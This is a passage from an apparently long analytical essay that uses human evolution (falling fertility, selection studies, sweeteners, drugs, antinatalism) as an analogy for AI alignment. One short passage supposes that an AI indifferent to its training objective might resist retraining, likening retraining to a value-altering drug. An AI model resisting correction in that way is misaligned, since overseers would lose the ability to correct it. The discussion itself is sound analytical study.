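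However, the payoff would be hard to find in Sweden. The country had a strong welfare state and low inequality, so a child from a large family could usually still afford to marry and have children. It also had no war or famine in those years, and some theorists expect small, wealthy families to gain their advantage during such crises, when poorer lineages die out. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, finds little support for this idea. Modellers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which lineages that breed late and have few children outlast the others, and no data yet show such lineages turning their wealth into extra descendants. The Swedish measure also omits help given to nieces and nephews, which inclusive fitness counts. For most people, that help would have to be very large to make up for the children they did not have.

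### What people pursue in place of descendants

Pritchett's surveys tied a country's fertility closely to the number of children women want. Kaplan and colleagues explain why women came to want fewer in terms of skills. Foragers have almost no wealth except the food they eat. A well-fed woman conceives more easily, so extra food leads to more children without anyone planning it. No mechanism in the body turns money or land into births.

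Children also came to need more education in modern economies, because employers began to pay much more for it and falling death rates gave people more working years to benefit from it. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that selection had already made parents willing to support children through years of learning to hunt and gather. That willingness now leads parents to support children through years of schooling, and because each child costs more, they have fewer.

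They cite delayed childbearing as a further reason that fertility falls below two children per woman. Educated people spend longer training and choosing a partner, and by then some can no longer have all the children they wanted. Surveys of family size also record this shortfall. Meanwhile, contraception has reduced the number of couples who have more children than they planned.

On this account, people try to raise capable, well-paid children and have careers of their own. The school marks and incomes in Uppsala fit it well. But Kaplan and colleagues admit that they ran some of their analyses before they formed the hypotheses, which makes the fit less impressive. They also expected below-replacement fertility mainly among the most educated. That cannot be true of Thailand today, because a national average of 0.87 births per woman is possible only if women with little schooling also have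 small families.

Other researchers put more weight on status. In many pre-industrial societies, successful men had more children, so selection may have favoured a desire for rank. The link between rank and number of descendants, once strong, is now weak. Rank is also relative, so pursuing it takes a lot of money and effort. A place at a good school is worth having partly because other children did not get it, and every family that pays for tutoring puts pressure on the rest to do the same. Colleran describes models in which "arms races" of this kind drive fertility down. In another version, adults compete for their own rank, and prestigious jobs go to people who put off having children. Competition for rank would help to explain Singapore's disappointing results, since a grant that every family receives does not raise any family's rank.

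People copy much of what they do from those who seem successful or from the majority, so cultural transmission could help explain falling fertility without assuming that parents calculate at all. Copying is quicker and safer than working everything out alone, so selection could favour it even though it sometimes spreads habits that reduce fitness. If admired teachers and officials have two children, others may copy their family size along with their clothes and manner of speech. Relatives tend to encourage one another to have children, and people who move to a city hear less of this because they spend more time with friends and colleagues. In these explanations, people copy small families as part of pursuing a respectable, normal life, and may not be giving up children for anything in particular.

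Schooling changes a person's earnings, competitors and acquaintances at once, so these explanations are hard to test against one another. They may also be compatible. Colleran suggests that different causes could start a decline, spread it and keep fertility low. For example, the first families might have fewer children because returns to education are rising, and people whose own circumstances had barely changed might then imitate them. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy, social norms and smartphones as causes of recent declines, and find no single one big enough to explain a fall across so many countries.

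### Neglect through competing aims

None of these explanations involves hostility to fitness, and many parents of an only child look forward to grandchildren. But these parents aren't trying to maximize their fitness either. A couple with that goal would conclude from Goodman and colleagues' results that they should have another baby, even if it lowered the first child's school marks. Few parents would see the results as a reason to do so.

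People weigh their desire for children against their wish for money, rank, education and free time, but they give no weight to fitness itself. Nothing therefore stops these other aims from reducing fitness further as they become more attractive or children become more expensive. This fits well with the premise that people neglected fitness without attacking it, but neglect can still reduce fitness greatly. If each generation has one child for ordinary reasons, such as a demanding job or a small flat, a woman's genetic contribution falls to about a thousandth in ten generations, although none of her descendants wanted that.

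## Population growth and continuing selection

Birth rates have fallen in most countries, yet more people are alive now than ever before. Some writers conclude that nothing has gone wrong in evolutionary terms. Others reply that population size is the wrong measure, because selection never favoured large populations as such.

### The argument from success

Jacob Cannell argues in a forum essay, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, that human evolution is a case of successful alignment. The "sharp left turn" is the moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up, which Soares had compared to humans inventing condoms. Cannell takes evolution's objective to be something like the number of copies of human genes. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts the human score above 10,000.

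He thinks critics who point to condoms focus on one part of a design and ignore how well the whole works. Selection gave people many overlapping drives instead of a wish for fitness, and those drives can fail in many individuals without endangering the species.

Cannell treats extinction as the failure that matters, because the fear about AI is that it will reduce the human population to zero. If intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, he would expect archaeologists to have found the ruins of intelligent species that died out, such as cities built by dinosaurs, but they have found none. He admits that humans could not be here to ask the question if their own ancestors had died out this way, but the remains of other species would still be visible. The absence of ruins is weak evidence, however, because there may have been no earlier species intelligent enough to face the problem,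 in which case humans are the only example.

Critics also object that the count could still collapse, since people who do not care about their genes have built nuclear arsenals that put those genes at risk. Cannell replies that using a prediction of human extinction to argue that AI will cause it is circular. He is right about predictions concerning AI, but the objection about nuclear weapons is not circular, because those weapons already exist.

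### Total count and relative frequency

A more basic objection is that Cannell has the objective wrong. Selection acts on a gene's share of the population, so growth that multiplies every gene's copies by ten favours none of them. Cannell calls disputes over the exact definition "irrelevant and uninteresting", arguing that humans score well on any reasonable one.

TekhneMakre, a commenter on the essay, answers with two imaginary genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but every copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B makes its carriers reproduce slightly less than others, but every copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly more. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A couple needs two surviving offspring to replace itself, and for simplicity, either both partners carry the gene or neither does.

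| Share of the species carrying the gene | Gene A: carriers' offspring | Gene A: others' offspring | Gene B: carriers' offspring | Gene B: others' offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.20 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Half | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.30 |
| Almost all | 1.54 | 1.40 | 2.34 | 2.60 |

In every row, carriers of A do better than their neighbours with B, so A spreads until everyone has it and B disappears. By then the species is shrinking, whereas it would grow if everyone carried B. A process that maximized the number of animals would keep B and remove A.

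Another commenter finds this standard absurd, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would count as a complete success if all ten survivors carried it. Defenders accept this result because selection does nothing to avoid extinction, so the collapse is a failure only if the goal was for the species to survive.

Cannell answers that selection also operates between groups and between species. A gene that harms its species may lose in the long run, and organisms have evolved defences against stretches of DNA that copy themselves at the body's expense. TekhneMakre replies that by far the most selection happens among genes within a population. He grants that selection comes closer to raising the total count while a species spreads into empty space, but the space soon fills. He also complains that Cannell has picked an extreme result of the process and declared that it was the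 aim all along, and that anyone who does this will never find a case of misalignment.

The critics describe selection more accurately, but Cannell's measure is closer to what AI developers care about. A developer wants a good outcome for people, and would not be satisfied if training faithfully favoured some variants of a program over others while the outcome got worse. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the source objective represents what the shaping process rewards or what somebody hopes to get from it. Nobody hoped for anything from evolution, so anyone who uses the second reading has to choose the hoped-for outcome themselves.

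### Is fitness a target at all?

Sotala, who argued that people have always weighed children against other desires, also doubts that selection targeted fitness. In his view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. In a population of 100, the breeder lets all the light moths mate, along with some of the darker ones. The gene variant for lightness goes from 120 copies to 5,400 among the eggs and sperm of the chosen moths, so its fitness is 5,400/120 = 45. The variant for darkness goes from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. The breeder wanted light moths, and it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. The two fitness figures measure how much the breeder's preference favoured lightness. The same equations apply if birds do the choosing.

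The favoured trait can also change. Light peppered moths were once the norm in England, dark ones replaced them in cities blackened by soot, and light ones returned when the air got cleaner. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. Suppose some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours to death. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another, and each has less energy left for fruit. Sotala concludes that there was no single thing for humans to drift away from. Selection favoured people who cared for their offspring, among many other traits, and most people still care for theirs.

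Those who defend the comparison with AI accept most of the biology but reply that the favoured colour did not change at random. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because birds overlooked them there. Survival and reproduction therefore explain both changes of direction, which neither colour alone can explain. The breeder's case is different because a breeder could pick a colour at random, and that choice would determine each variant's fitness.

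They also deny that the argument needs a fixed target. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, might be rewarded for a tactic early in training but not after its opponents had learned the defence. Sotala responds that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning throughout, whereas selection can reverse itself completely. Some bacteria gain an advantage by making a toxin and its antidote. Once every rival is immune, they do better by dropping the toxin, and then the antidote too, after which making the toxin becomes an advantage again.

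This response does not fully answer the objection, since each reversal happens because the other strategy now leaves more bacteria. Sotala's argument about what selection could have put into a mind is stronger. Selection rewarded many separate desires, some only loosely connected to offspring, and never trained a creature on the single goal of fitness. An AI company can keep one criterion throughout training, so he thinks the company's goal may carry over better than fitness did.

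### What each standard implies for drift

| Standard | Result so far | What would count as drift |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of people | A very large success | A fall towards extinction |
| Share of gene copies relative to other people's | Many people leave far fewer copies than they could | Choices that lower a person's share |
| The particular traits that selection favoured | Most are still present | Losing one of them, such as the desire for children |

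Human drift looks slight by the first and third standards and large by the second, but none of the three shows that people value fitness. The human population grew mainly because death rates fell, and people fought disease to save themselves and their children, not to spread their genes. A commenter on Cannell's essay suggests measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and notes that cattle would then outrank humans, but only because people breed them for food. Cattle reached that total without wanting it, so a high total for humans does not show that humans want it either.

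Cannell's argument shows at most that indifference has not so far reduced the number of copies of human genes. During that time, the things people wanted, such as health and food, still tended to help more of them survive. Fertility below replacement is a sign that this link has weakened, so the good result on the first standard may be temporary.

### Selection in present-day populations

Selection may be repairing the coupling by itself. If people differ genetically in how many children they tend to have, those who have more will pass on the tendency, and later generations will contain more people like them. One commenter on Cannell's essay expects people to "start to really love getting children" for this reason.

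Geneticists can look for such a change with polygenic scores. A score adds up many small genetic differences, each weighted by how strongly it correlated with a trait, such as years of schooling, in earlier studies. Researchers then check whether people with higher scores have more or fewer children.

Beauchamp (2016), in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, studied people of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953, drawn from a survey that follows about 20,000 Americans. He tested genetic scores for seven traits, including height, body mass and cholesterol. The clearest result was that selection was lowering the genetic tendency towards schooling by about one and a half months per generation, while actual schooling rose by far more. He warns against projecting this figure beyond a single generation. Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016) wrote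 a commentary on his paper, *When genes and environment disagree*, to prevent misreadings of it.

A much larger study covers a good part of a whole nation. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, examined 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Their score for education has a standard deviation of 1, and each additional unit went with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. Women in the sample had 2.84 children on average. Since a mother supplies half of her child's genes, the women's contribution to the change in the average score per generation is roughly:

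(−0.084 / 2) / 2.84 ≈ −0.015

After adding the men's contribution and allowing for people with high scores having their children later, the researchers estimated that the score falls by about 0.010 units per decade. At that rate, a fall of one unit would take about a thousand years. They also measured the score directly in successive birth years. It fell by 0.012 units per decade among people born from 1940 onwards, which agrees with the estimate to within the margin of error.

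Nearly all of the effect comes from early births. The score does not predict how many children a woman has at age 22 or older. Schooling explains only part of the pattern. Among women whose education was on record, each unit of the score was associated with 0.097 fewer children, or 0.071 fewer when Kong and colleagues compared women with equal education.

*Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans* (Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2018) compared the traits of 217,728 women and 158,638 men in the UK Biobank, a health database of over 500,000 volunteers, with their number of children. Usable genetic data were available for somewhat fewer people. Selection on most traits was weak, about a tenth as strong as the range found in other species. Number of children had its strongest genetic link with a woman's age at first birth, a correlation of −0.59 on a scale where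 −1 would mean that the same genetic differences always push the two in opposite directions. For women's education the genetic correlation was −0.32. Once the researchers allowed for age at first birth, more educated women had slightly more children, so selection seems to favour early motherhood and affect schooling only incidentally.

Later studies mostly agree that change is slow. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* calculated 33 scores for 409,629 people in the same database and found that several had shifted by around 5 per cent of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, though emigration or the choice of volunteers could also have caused the shifts. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* tested a theory that selection on these scores is stronger among poorer, less educated, unmarried or younger parents. The prediction held for poorer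 and unmarried parents but not for less educated or younger ones. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) found that selection on education ran in opposite directions in women and men.

The scores are imperfect measures of inheritance because parents who pass on genes linked to schooling also tend to provide a home that favours it. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* compared 1,095 children with both of their parents. Adjusting for the parents' scores shrank the link between a child's education score and exam results by about a third. UK Biobank volunteers are also healthier than average, and everyone analysed had lived to at least their mid-forties, so the data leave out selection through early death.

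The direction of selection may not last either. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026) detected a long-term increase in the genetic predictor of schooling, the opposite of the recent trend in Iceland. Schools did not exist for most of that time, so selection must have acted on something else that the same genes affect. This fits Sotala's view that the favoured traits keep changing.

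The measured change would correct human drift very little. If each unit of the Icelandic score is associated with 0.084 fewer children and the average score falls by 0.1 units per century, the increase after a century would be less than 0.01 children per woman. Kong and colleagues think their score captures only part of the relevant genes and the full decline could be nearly three times as fast. Scaling up both figures on their assumptions gives an increase of about 0.07 children per woman per century. By comparison, Singapore's fertility rate fell by 0.37 children per woman in the past decade.

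These studies also don't show that selection is making people care more about fitness, or even about children. Fieder and Huber (2026), in *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting*, studied 5,693 people from Wisconsin. Delay discounting is the tendency to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. People with a high genetic score for it also had lower scores for education and higher scores for having children early. This link between scores does not prove that impatience causes early births, but it shows how selection could raise fertility through a new proxy, such as impatience, and leave people as indifferent to their genes as before.

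### When family size is partly inherited

Polygenic scores for schooling could miss much of what makes people have large families. Another approach is to measure how closely people's family sizes resemble their parents'. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, applied this approach to the United Nations' population forecasts, which assume that fertility in countries past the demographic transition will settle around a long-term average. They replaced this assumption with a model in which people partly inherit their fertility. In their model, fertility rises because children from large families tend to have larger families themselves and make up a growing share of each generation.

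The model rests on the breeder's equation, which farmers' advisers use to predict the results of selective breeding:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*R* is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. *S* is the difference between the trait's average in a whole generation and its average among the members who become parents, counting each parent once per child. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on.

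Suppose that, of ten women, two have no children, two have one, four have two and two have three. They average 1.6 children. But the 16 children come from families with an average of 2.25 children, because childless women are left out and larger families are counted once for each child. The difference, *S*, is 0.65. Sanjak and colleagues put the heritability of number of children at 0.056 for women and 0.033 for men. Using the higher figure for both sexes, people in the next generation would average 0.036 more children, and a rise from 1.6 to 2.1 would take about 14 generations if nothing else changed. With a heritability of 0.2, it would take about four.

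The result therefore depends heavily on the heritability of family size, which is not well known. Sanjak and colleagues counted only common genetic variants, so the true heritability could be higher than their estimate. But heritability should in theory be low for any trait so closely tied to fitness, because past selection should have used up most of the useful variation. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* suggests, however, that the upheavals of the past 200 years temporarily raised this heritability by changing which traits affect family size. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition* finds Collins and Page's idea highly plausible but calls their paper "permeated with strong assumptions".

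Children can also learn family size from their parents. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled the fertility decline as the spread of new ways of life, which people pick up partly from their parents and partly from others. In this model too, the children of large families gradually become more numerous and fertility recovers. Fertility can stay low only if new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing, which seems plausible given how often work, housing and entertainment have changed within a single lifetime.

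Other demographers object that a group with large families need not grow, because its birth rate may fall, as has happened in many populations, or its children may leave. If women in a religious community have four children each but only 40 per cent of the children keep to its way of life, an average of 1.6 children per woman stay, which is below replacement. For the group to grow, children must resemble their parents closely enough to outweigh such losses.

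The evidence on that resemblance is mixed. Kolk and colleagues describe it as substantial and growing over time. *Intergenerational fertility correlations in contemporary developing counties* found it positive but usually small, and stronger among women without schooling and women in rural areas. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition*, using data from 40 developing countries, argues that the resemblance between mothers and daughters weakens and then strengthens during a fertility decline, a process that first speeds up the decline and later slows it. If so, low-fertility countries could still be near the start of a recovery.

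One forecast of this kind has already done badly. Fertility rose slightly in several rich countries before 2012, and Jason Collins and Oliver Richards proposed in the same discussion paper on ageing that this was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels. Collins (2013) repeated the claim in a blog post, *Fertility is going to go up*. Fertility in Singapore and many other rich countries has fallen since then. This suggests that they were wrong to attribute a short upturn to selection, since a change in the timing of births could equally well produce one. It does not refute the theory, because a dozen years is less than half a generation.

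### A correction that nobody notices

If selection does restore fertility, each person will keep the desires they have, and the population will change because some people leave more descendants than others. An Icelander born in 1980 could not have noticed the average education score falling, and geneticists needed more than 100,000 genomes to detect it. People have not resisted this process, but they have had no occasion to resist it.

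Their acquiescence is therefore poor evidence about how people would react to a fast, visible correction. Suppose a government offered a drug that made its citizens want six children. Many would refuse it, because they would lose careers, money and free time, and because people generally resist having their values altered from outside. A person who never thinks about her genes could still fight hard against a change that would help spread them, to keep the other things she wants.

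The difference matters for the comparison with AI because developers correct a system by retraining it, which changes that system's own behaviour in days or weeks. Retraining is much more like the drug than like selection among Icelanders. An AI that was merely indifferent to its training objective might accept retraining or resist it, depending on what it stood to lose. The human record under natural selection contains no example of either response.

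## Sweeteners, drugs and other novel pleasures

Animals usually recognise food or a mate by a few cues, such as a taste, a colour or a shape. A crude cue can work as long as little else in the animal's surroundings shares it. People can now manufacture the cue by itself, often in a stronger form than in nature, and so satisfy a desire without getting the benefit that used to come with it.

### Gulls, songbirds and beer bottles

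The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen called such exaggerated cues "supernormal stimuli". A herring gull has a red spot on its yellow bill, and its chicks peck at the spot to make the parent bring up food. When Tinbergen showed chicks a series of models and counted their pecks, they pecked more at a red knitting needle with three white bands than at an accurate model of a gull's head. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs preferred a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, although it was so large that they kept sliding off. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a paper proposing that a jellyfish-like animal lures young rockfish in a similar way, mentions adult birds that chose to sit on a gigantic cubical "egg".

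A chick that pecks hardest at the reddest, most striking thing in the nest will be fed, because that thing is the parent's bill. There was no selection pressure for an upper limit on this response as long as nothing in nature was redder or more striking than the bill. Cues can also add up, and *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* explains that an object combining several of them may attract an animal more than almost any natural object does.

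The best-known accidental case comes from Western Australia. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded brown beer bottles. Gwynne and Rentz laid four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers moved it. One stayed on while ants bit its genitals. The bottles had long been dry, so the beer was not the attraction, according to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013). A wine bottle of a different brown attracted no beetles. The beer bottles had small bumps near the base, which reflected light much as a female's dimpled wing covers do.

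Gwynne explained in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011) that males had evolved to prefer the largest brown female, since larger females carry more eggs. Sperm takes little energy to make, so a male loses little from an occasional mistake, and selection had not made males very careful. The bottles made the mistake common, and females probably lost mates as a result. Ants pulled males off the glass and left pieces of them on the ground. But six beetles are too few to establish how badly the species suffered. KUNC adds that the brewers removed the bumps from the bottles to protect the beetles, but Gwynne had been unable to verify this.

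The beetle presumably cannot tell a bottle from a female, but a person who puts sucralose in coffee knows that it is not sugar and often chooses it for that reason. The human cases, unlike the beetle's, therefore show what an animal does when it understands that the cue is present without the benefit.

### Sweetness without calories

Most vertebrates have the two genes that let humans taste sweetness. SAPIENS notes that genes tend to decay unless selection preserves them, so these two have probably been useful for hundreds of millions of years. The usual explanation is that sweetness signals energy. *There is way too much serendipity*, a forum post, argues that sweetness is a poor guide to energy content among sugars, and that most wild plants contained barely enough sugar for people to taste. An imprecise cue can still be useful, but these claims suggest that sweetness was only loosely tied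 to nutrition long before anyone made a sweetener.

Sucralose separates sweetness from energy almost completely. It is about 600 times sweeter than sugar, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA acknowledges scientific uncertainties about behaviour of sucralose when heated*, and supplies no usable energy in the amounts people eat. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use sucralose, like birth control, to argue that people kept the pleasure and dropped the benefit once they had enough control over their surroundings.

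*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argues that the sucralose example supports the opposite conclusion. If evolution was "trying" to do anything, it was to make people reproduce, and eating calories was only a means. Where food is plentiful, a taste for sweet things makes people obese, which harms their health and fertility. Sucralose would then be a "patch" that brings people closer to evolution's goal. The review also notes that nobody starves because they eat sweetener instead of food.

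Sweetness once led people to calories, and calories once led to more surviving children. Cheap food has weakened the link between calories and surviving children, and in some people reversed it, so sweeteners that provide sweetness without calories may now help people reproduce. But this does not show that people who drink diet soda care about their fertility. Most would enjoy it just as much if it had no effect on how many children they could have.

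It is also uncertain whether sweeteners help people control their weight. UN News' *WHO advises against use of artificial sweeteners for weight control* (2023) reports that the World Health Organization advised against using them for this purpose after reviewing the evidence. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable view from three groups of European trials. In one, people who had just lost weight either used sweeteners or avoided them for a year. The users kept off 1.6 kg more, though body fat did not differ significantly between the two groups. In another, six months on a very sweet diet did not make people like sweetness more. Čad and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to observational studies, since people who are already gaining weight may switch to sweeteners. One of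 the 2026 review's authors works for the food company Cargill.

Researchers also disagree about whether sucralose increases hunger. Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues (2025), in *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation*, explain that sucralose tastes sweet but doesn't trigger the signals that normally suppress appetite after a sugary meal. They found more activity in the hypothalamus, which regulates appetite, after sucralose than after sugar. Abrams (2025), in *Calorie-free sweeteners can disrupt the brain’s appetite signals*, a university press release, adds that appetite increased too, especially in people with obesity. But people might well be hungrier after sucralose simply because they had taken in less energy than with sugar. Smeets, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners*, gave 30 young adults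 of healthy weight sucralose, sugar and plain water on different days and found no difference in blood flow to the hypothalamus. Their study provides little evidence about people with obesity, and the ingredients company Tate & Lyle made the drinks and employs one of the researchers.

Sucralose seems to do its users very little harm. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reassessed it in February 2026 and found current uses safe. According to its plain-language summary, EFSA kept the acceptable daily intake at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For someone who weighs 60 kg, this is 900 milligrams a day, about as sweet as half a kilogram of sugar. None of these studies measured whether people who use sweeteners have more or fewer children.

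### Ultra-processed food

Manufacturers make ultra-processed foods, such as packaged snacks, soft drinks and many ready meals, largely from refined ingredients and additives. Unlike sucralose, these foods usually contain plenty of calories. People who eat a lot of them tend to be heavier, but they also tend to differ from other people in income and habits, so researchers needed an experiment to test whether the foods themselves cause weight gain.

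Kevin Hall, then at the US National Institutes of Health, and colleagues housed 20 adults in a hospital ward for four weeks (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019, *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*). Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on a minimally processed one, in random order. The meals offered on both diets contained the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and participants could eat as much or as little as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories more a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, whereas they lost 0.9 kg on the minimally processed one.

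The idea of a supernormal pleasure fits this result badly, since participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant and greater enjoyment does not seem to explain the extra eating. Participants ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had more calories per gram, so they may have taken in more calories before they felt full. If so, fullness came too late to prevent the extra eating, and the food did not need to strengthen the desire to eat.

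Later trials support the main result, but the size of the effect varies. Hamano, Sawada and colleagues (2024), in *Ultra-processed foods cause weight gain and increased energy intake associated with reduced chewing frequency*, gave nine overweight Japanese men each diet for a week. The men ate about 800 kilocalories more a day on the ultra-processed diet and chewed less. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health*, had 55 adults in England eat each diet at home for eight weeks. Both diets followed official advice on healthy eating, and people lost about 2 per cent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1 per cent on ultra-processed food. Both the processing and the contents of the food therefore seem to matter.

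The people in these trials wanted a meal, and they gained weight as a side effect. Obesity can make conception harder, so it may leave some people with fewer descendants. But much of the illness it causes, including heart disease and many cancers, comes after people have finished having children, so it can harm a person terribly while hardly affecting their fitness.

### Drugs

Food has to pass the tongue and the gut before the brain registers a benefit, while drugs skip most of this process. Nesse and Berridge (1997), in *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective*, argue that pure drugs and fast ways of taking them, such as injection, are too new for selection to have prepared the brain for them. In ancestral conditions, a burst of pleasure usually followed something useful, such as food or sex. A drug that acts directly on the brain produces that pleasure when nothing useful has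 happened.

"Liking" is the pleasure a thing gives, while "wanting" is the pull that makes someone seek it out. Berridge's work with rats showed that liking can persist without wanting. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food but still showed the usual signs of pleasure when researchers put sugar water in their mouths. Addictive drugs can do the reverse and strengthen wanting while the pleasure fades. A long-term user may work hard to get a drug that he barely enjoys and would rather not want.

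Other drugs block bad feelings such as pain and anxiety. Nesse and Berridge regard these feelings as defences that selection favoured because they keep people away from danger, so blocking them has risks. Yet doctors can often block them safely, because a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed threat, and selection should therefore have produced defences that go off more often than they need to.

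Hagen, Sullivan and colleagues (2009), in *Ecology and neurobiology of toxin avoidance and the paradox of drug reward*, dispute part of this account, the claim that people find drugs rewarding because drugs are new. Nicotine and cocaine are poisons that plants evolved to deter the animals that eat them. Human ancestors were exposed to such poisons for a very long time, so they should have evolved to find them repellent. This is a good objection for plant drugs, but it has less force against the claim that the purity and speed of modern drugs are new, since chewing a leaf delivers far less of a drug, and far more slowly, than smoking or injecting an extract.

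Drug users want pleasure or relief, and often company. They bear most of the harm, but other people are harmed too. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including about 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke. Children of parents with an addiction may also suffer neglect. Heavy opioid use can reduce fertility directly by disrupting menstruation and lowering testosterone. Smokers cause harm because they want a cigarette, without any hostility toward the people around them or their own genes.

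### Sellers as a second optimiser

*An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* gives chocolate as an example of a supernormal stimulus. Producers, the paper notes, have fine-tuned their recipes for maximal effect, whereas the bottle resembled a female beetle by accident.

A company doesn't need a theory of human evolution to make products that people crave. It can try several recipes, keep the one that sells best and vary it again. Even without deliberate testing, firms whose products people crave will tend to outgrow firms with less appealing products. This is a selection process based on sales, and it can change a product within months while buyers' desires stay the same. Slower versions of this process occur in nature. For example, a cuckoo chick's begging call sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers, so the warblers raising it bring more food.

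Seeking sales can also lead companies to serve customers' health, as when they sell diet drinks to people who want to lose weight. But the company wants the purchase, and it may treat the customer's health as a means to that or ignore it. Cigarettes involve two kinds of indifference. The smoker gives no weight to his genes, and the seller may give little weight to the smoker, who can suffer as genes cannot.

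### People who correct their own drives

People also notice what their desires are doing to them, and many resist. They diet, give up alcohol, or keep biscuits out of the house. Some take medicines that change the desire itself. Semaglutide, for example, reduces appetite by imitating a hormone that the gut releases after eating. Wilding, Batterham and colleagues (2021), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity*, tested it in 1,961 people, all of whom also received advice on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, those on the drug had lost 14.9 per cent of their weight on average, compared with 2.4 per cent for those on a placebo.

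This could look like people pursuing inclusive fitness, because they are correcting a drive that once helped humans reproduce but now harms them. Weight loss can even restore ovulation in women who had stopped ovulating, so some of them become pregnant unexpectedly.

People generally diet for different reasons, though, such as to be healthy, to move more easily or to look better, and they judge the result by how they feel and look. Doctors tell women to use contraception while taking semaglutide and to stop the drug at least two months before trying to conceive, because it may harm a fetus. A woman can therefore correct her appetite and prevent a pregnancy on the same day without any sense of contradiction. Someone who was trying to have more descendants would see a tension between the two, and would judge any diet by whether it was likely to help.

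A defender of evolution's success could answer that wanting to be healthy and attractive helped our ancestors survive and find mates, so one evolved desire is checking another, much as Cannell expects overlapping drives to do. That may well be how the correction works, but it does not reliably restore fitness. People with anorexia nervosa restrict their food until they are dangerously thin, often because they intensely fear gaining weight, and women with the illness often stop menstruating. The desire that restrains their appetite harms their fitness, even though they have no wish to end their line.

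## People who refuse to reproduce and people who try to maximise it

People who use contraception, stop at one child or take drugs may reduce their fitness, but they are rarely thinking about their genes. Other people hold firm views about reproduction itself. Some refuse it on principle, and a few have had hundreds of children. If many humans opposed the success of their genes, or were committed to it, they should be easiest to find in these groups.

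### Antinatalism

Antinatalism is the view that having children is always or usually wrong. Its best-known defender, the South African philosopher David Benatar, argued in a 2006 book that coming into existence is always a serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* sets out his main argument, which rests on four claims:

1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
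3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless somebody exists who misses out on it.

Benatar compares a person's existence with that person's never having existed. He counts the pain in a life as bad and its absence as good, so never existing is better in that respect. He counts the pleasure as good but its absence as merely "not bad", so he sees no advantage in existing. On this view, every life is worse than never existing, however pleasant the life and however slight the pain. He thinks no life is worth starting, but he doesn't conclude that people should die, because a life may be worth continuing once somebody has it.

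Benatar defends the difference between the third and fourth claims by arguing that it would explain some common judgements. Most people think we have a duty not to create a child who would suffer terribly, but no duty to create a happy one. They are also sad about suffering in a distant country, but do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

Critics offer other explanations. David DeGrazia suggests that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to benefit, and that people also value the freedom to have children. Thaddeus Metz would restore the symmetry by calling the absence of pain "not bad" and the absence of pleasure "not good". Elizabeth Harman objects that "good" changes meaning during the argument. A world without some pain may be better, but the absence of that pain is not good *for* anyone if nobody exists. Draper (2023) accepts the asymmetry in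 *Benatar and Beyond* but denies that it makes never existing better.

Benatar also argues that people overrate their lives, because they remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and get used to misfortune. DeGrazia replies that many people are glad to be alive, and that this may itself be evidence that their lives go well.

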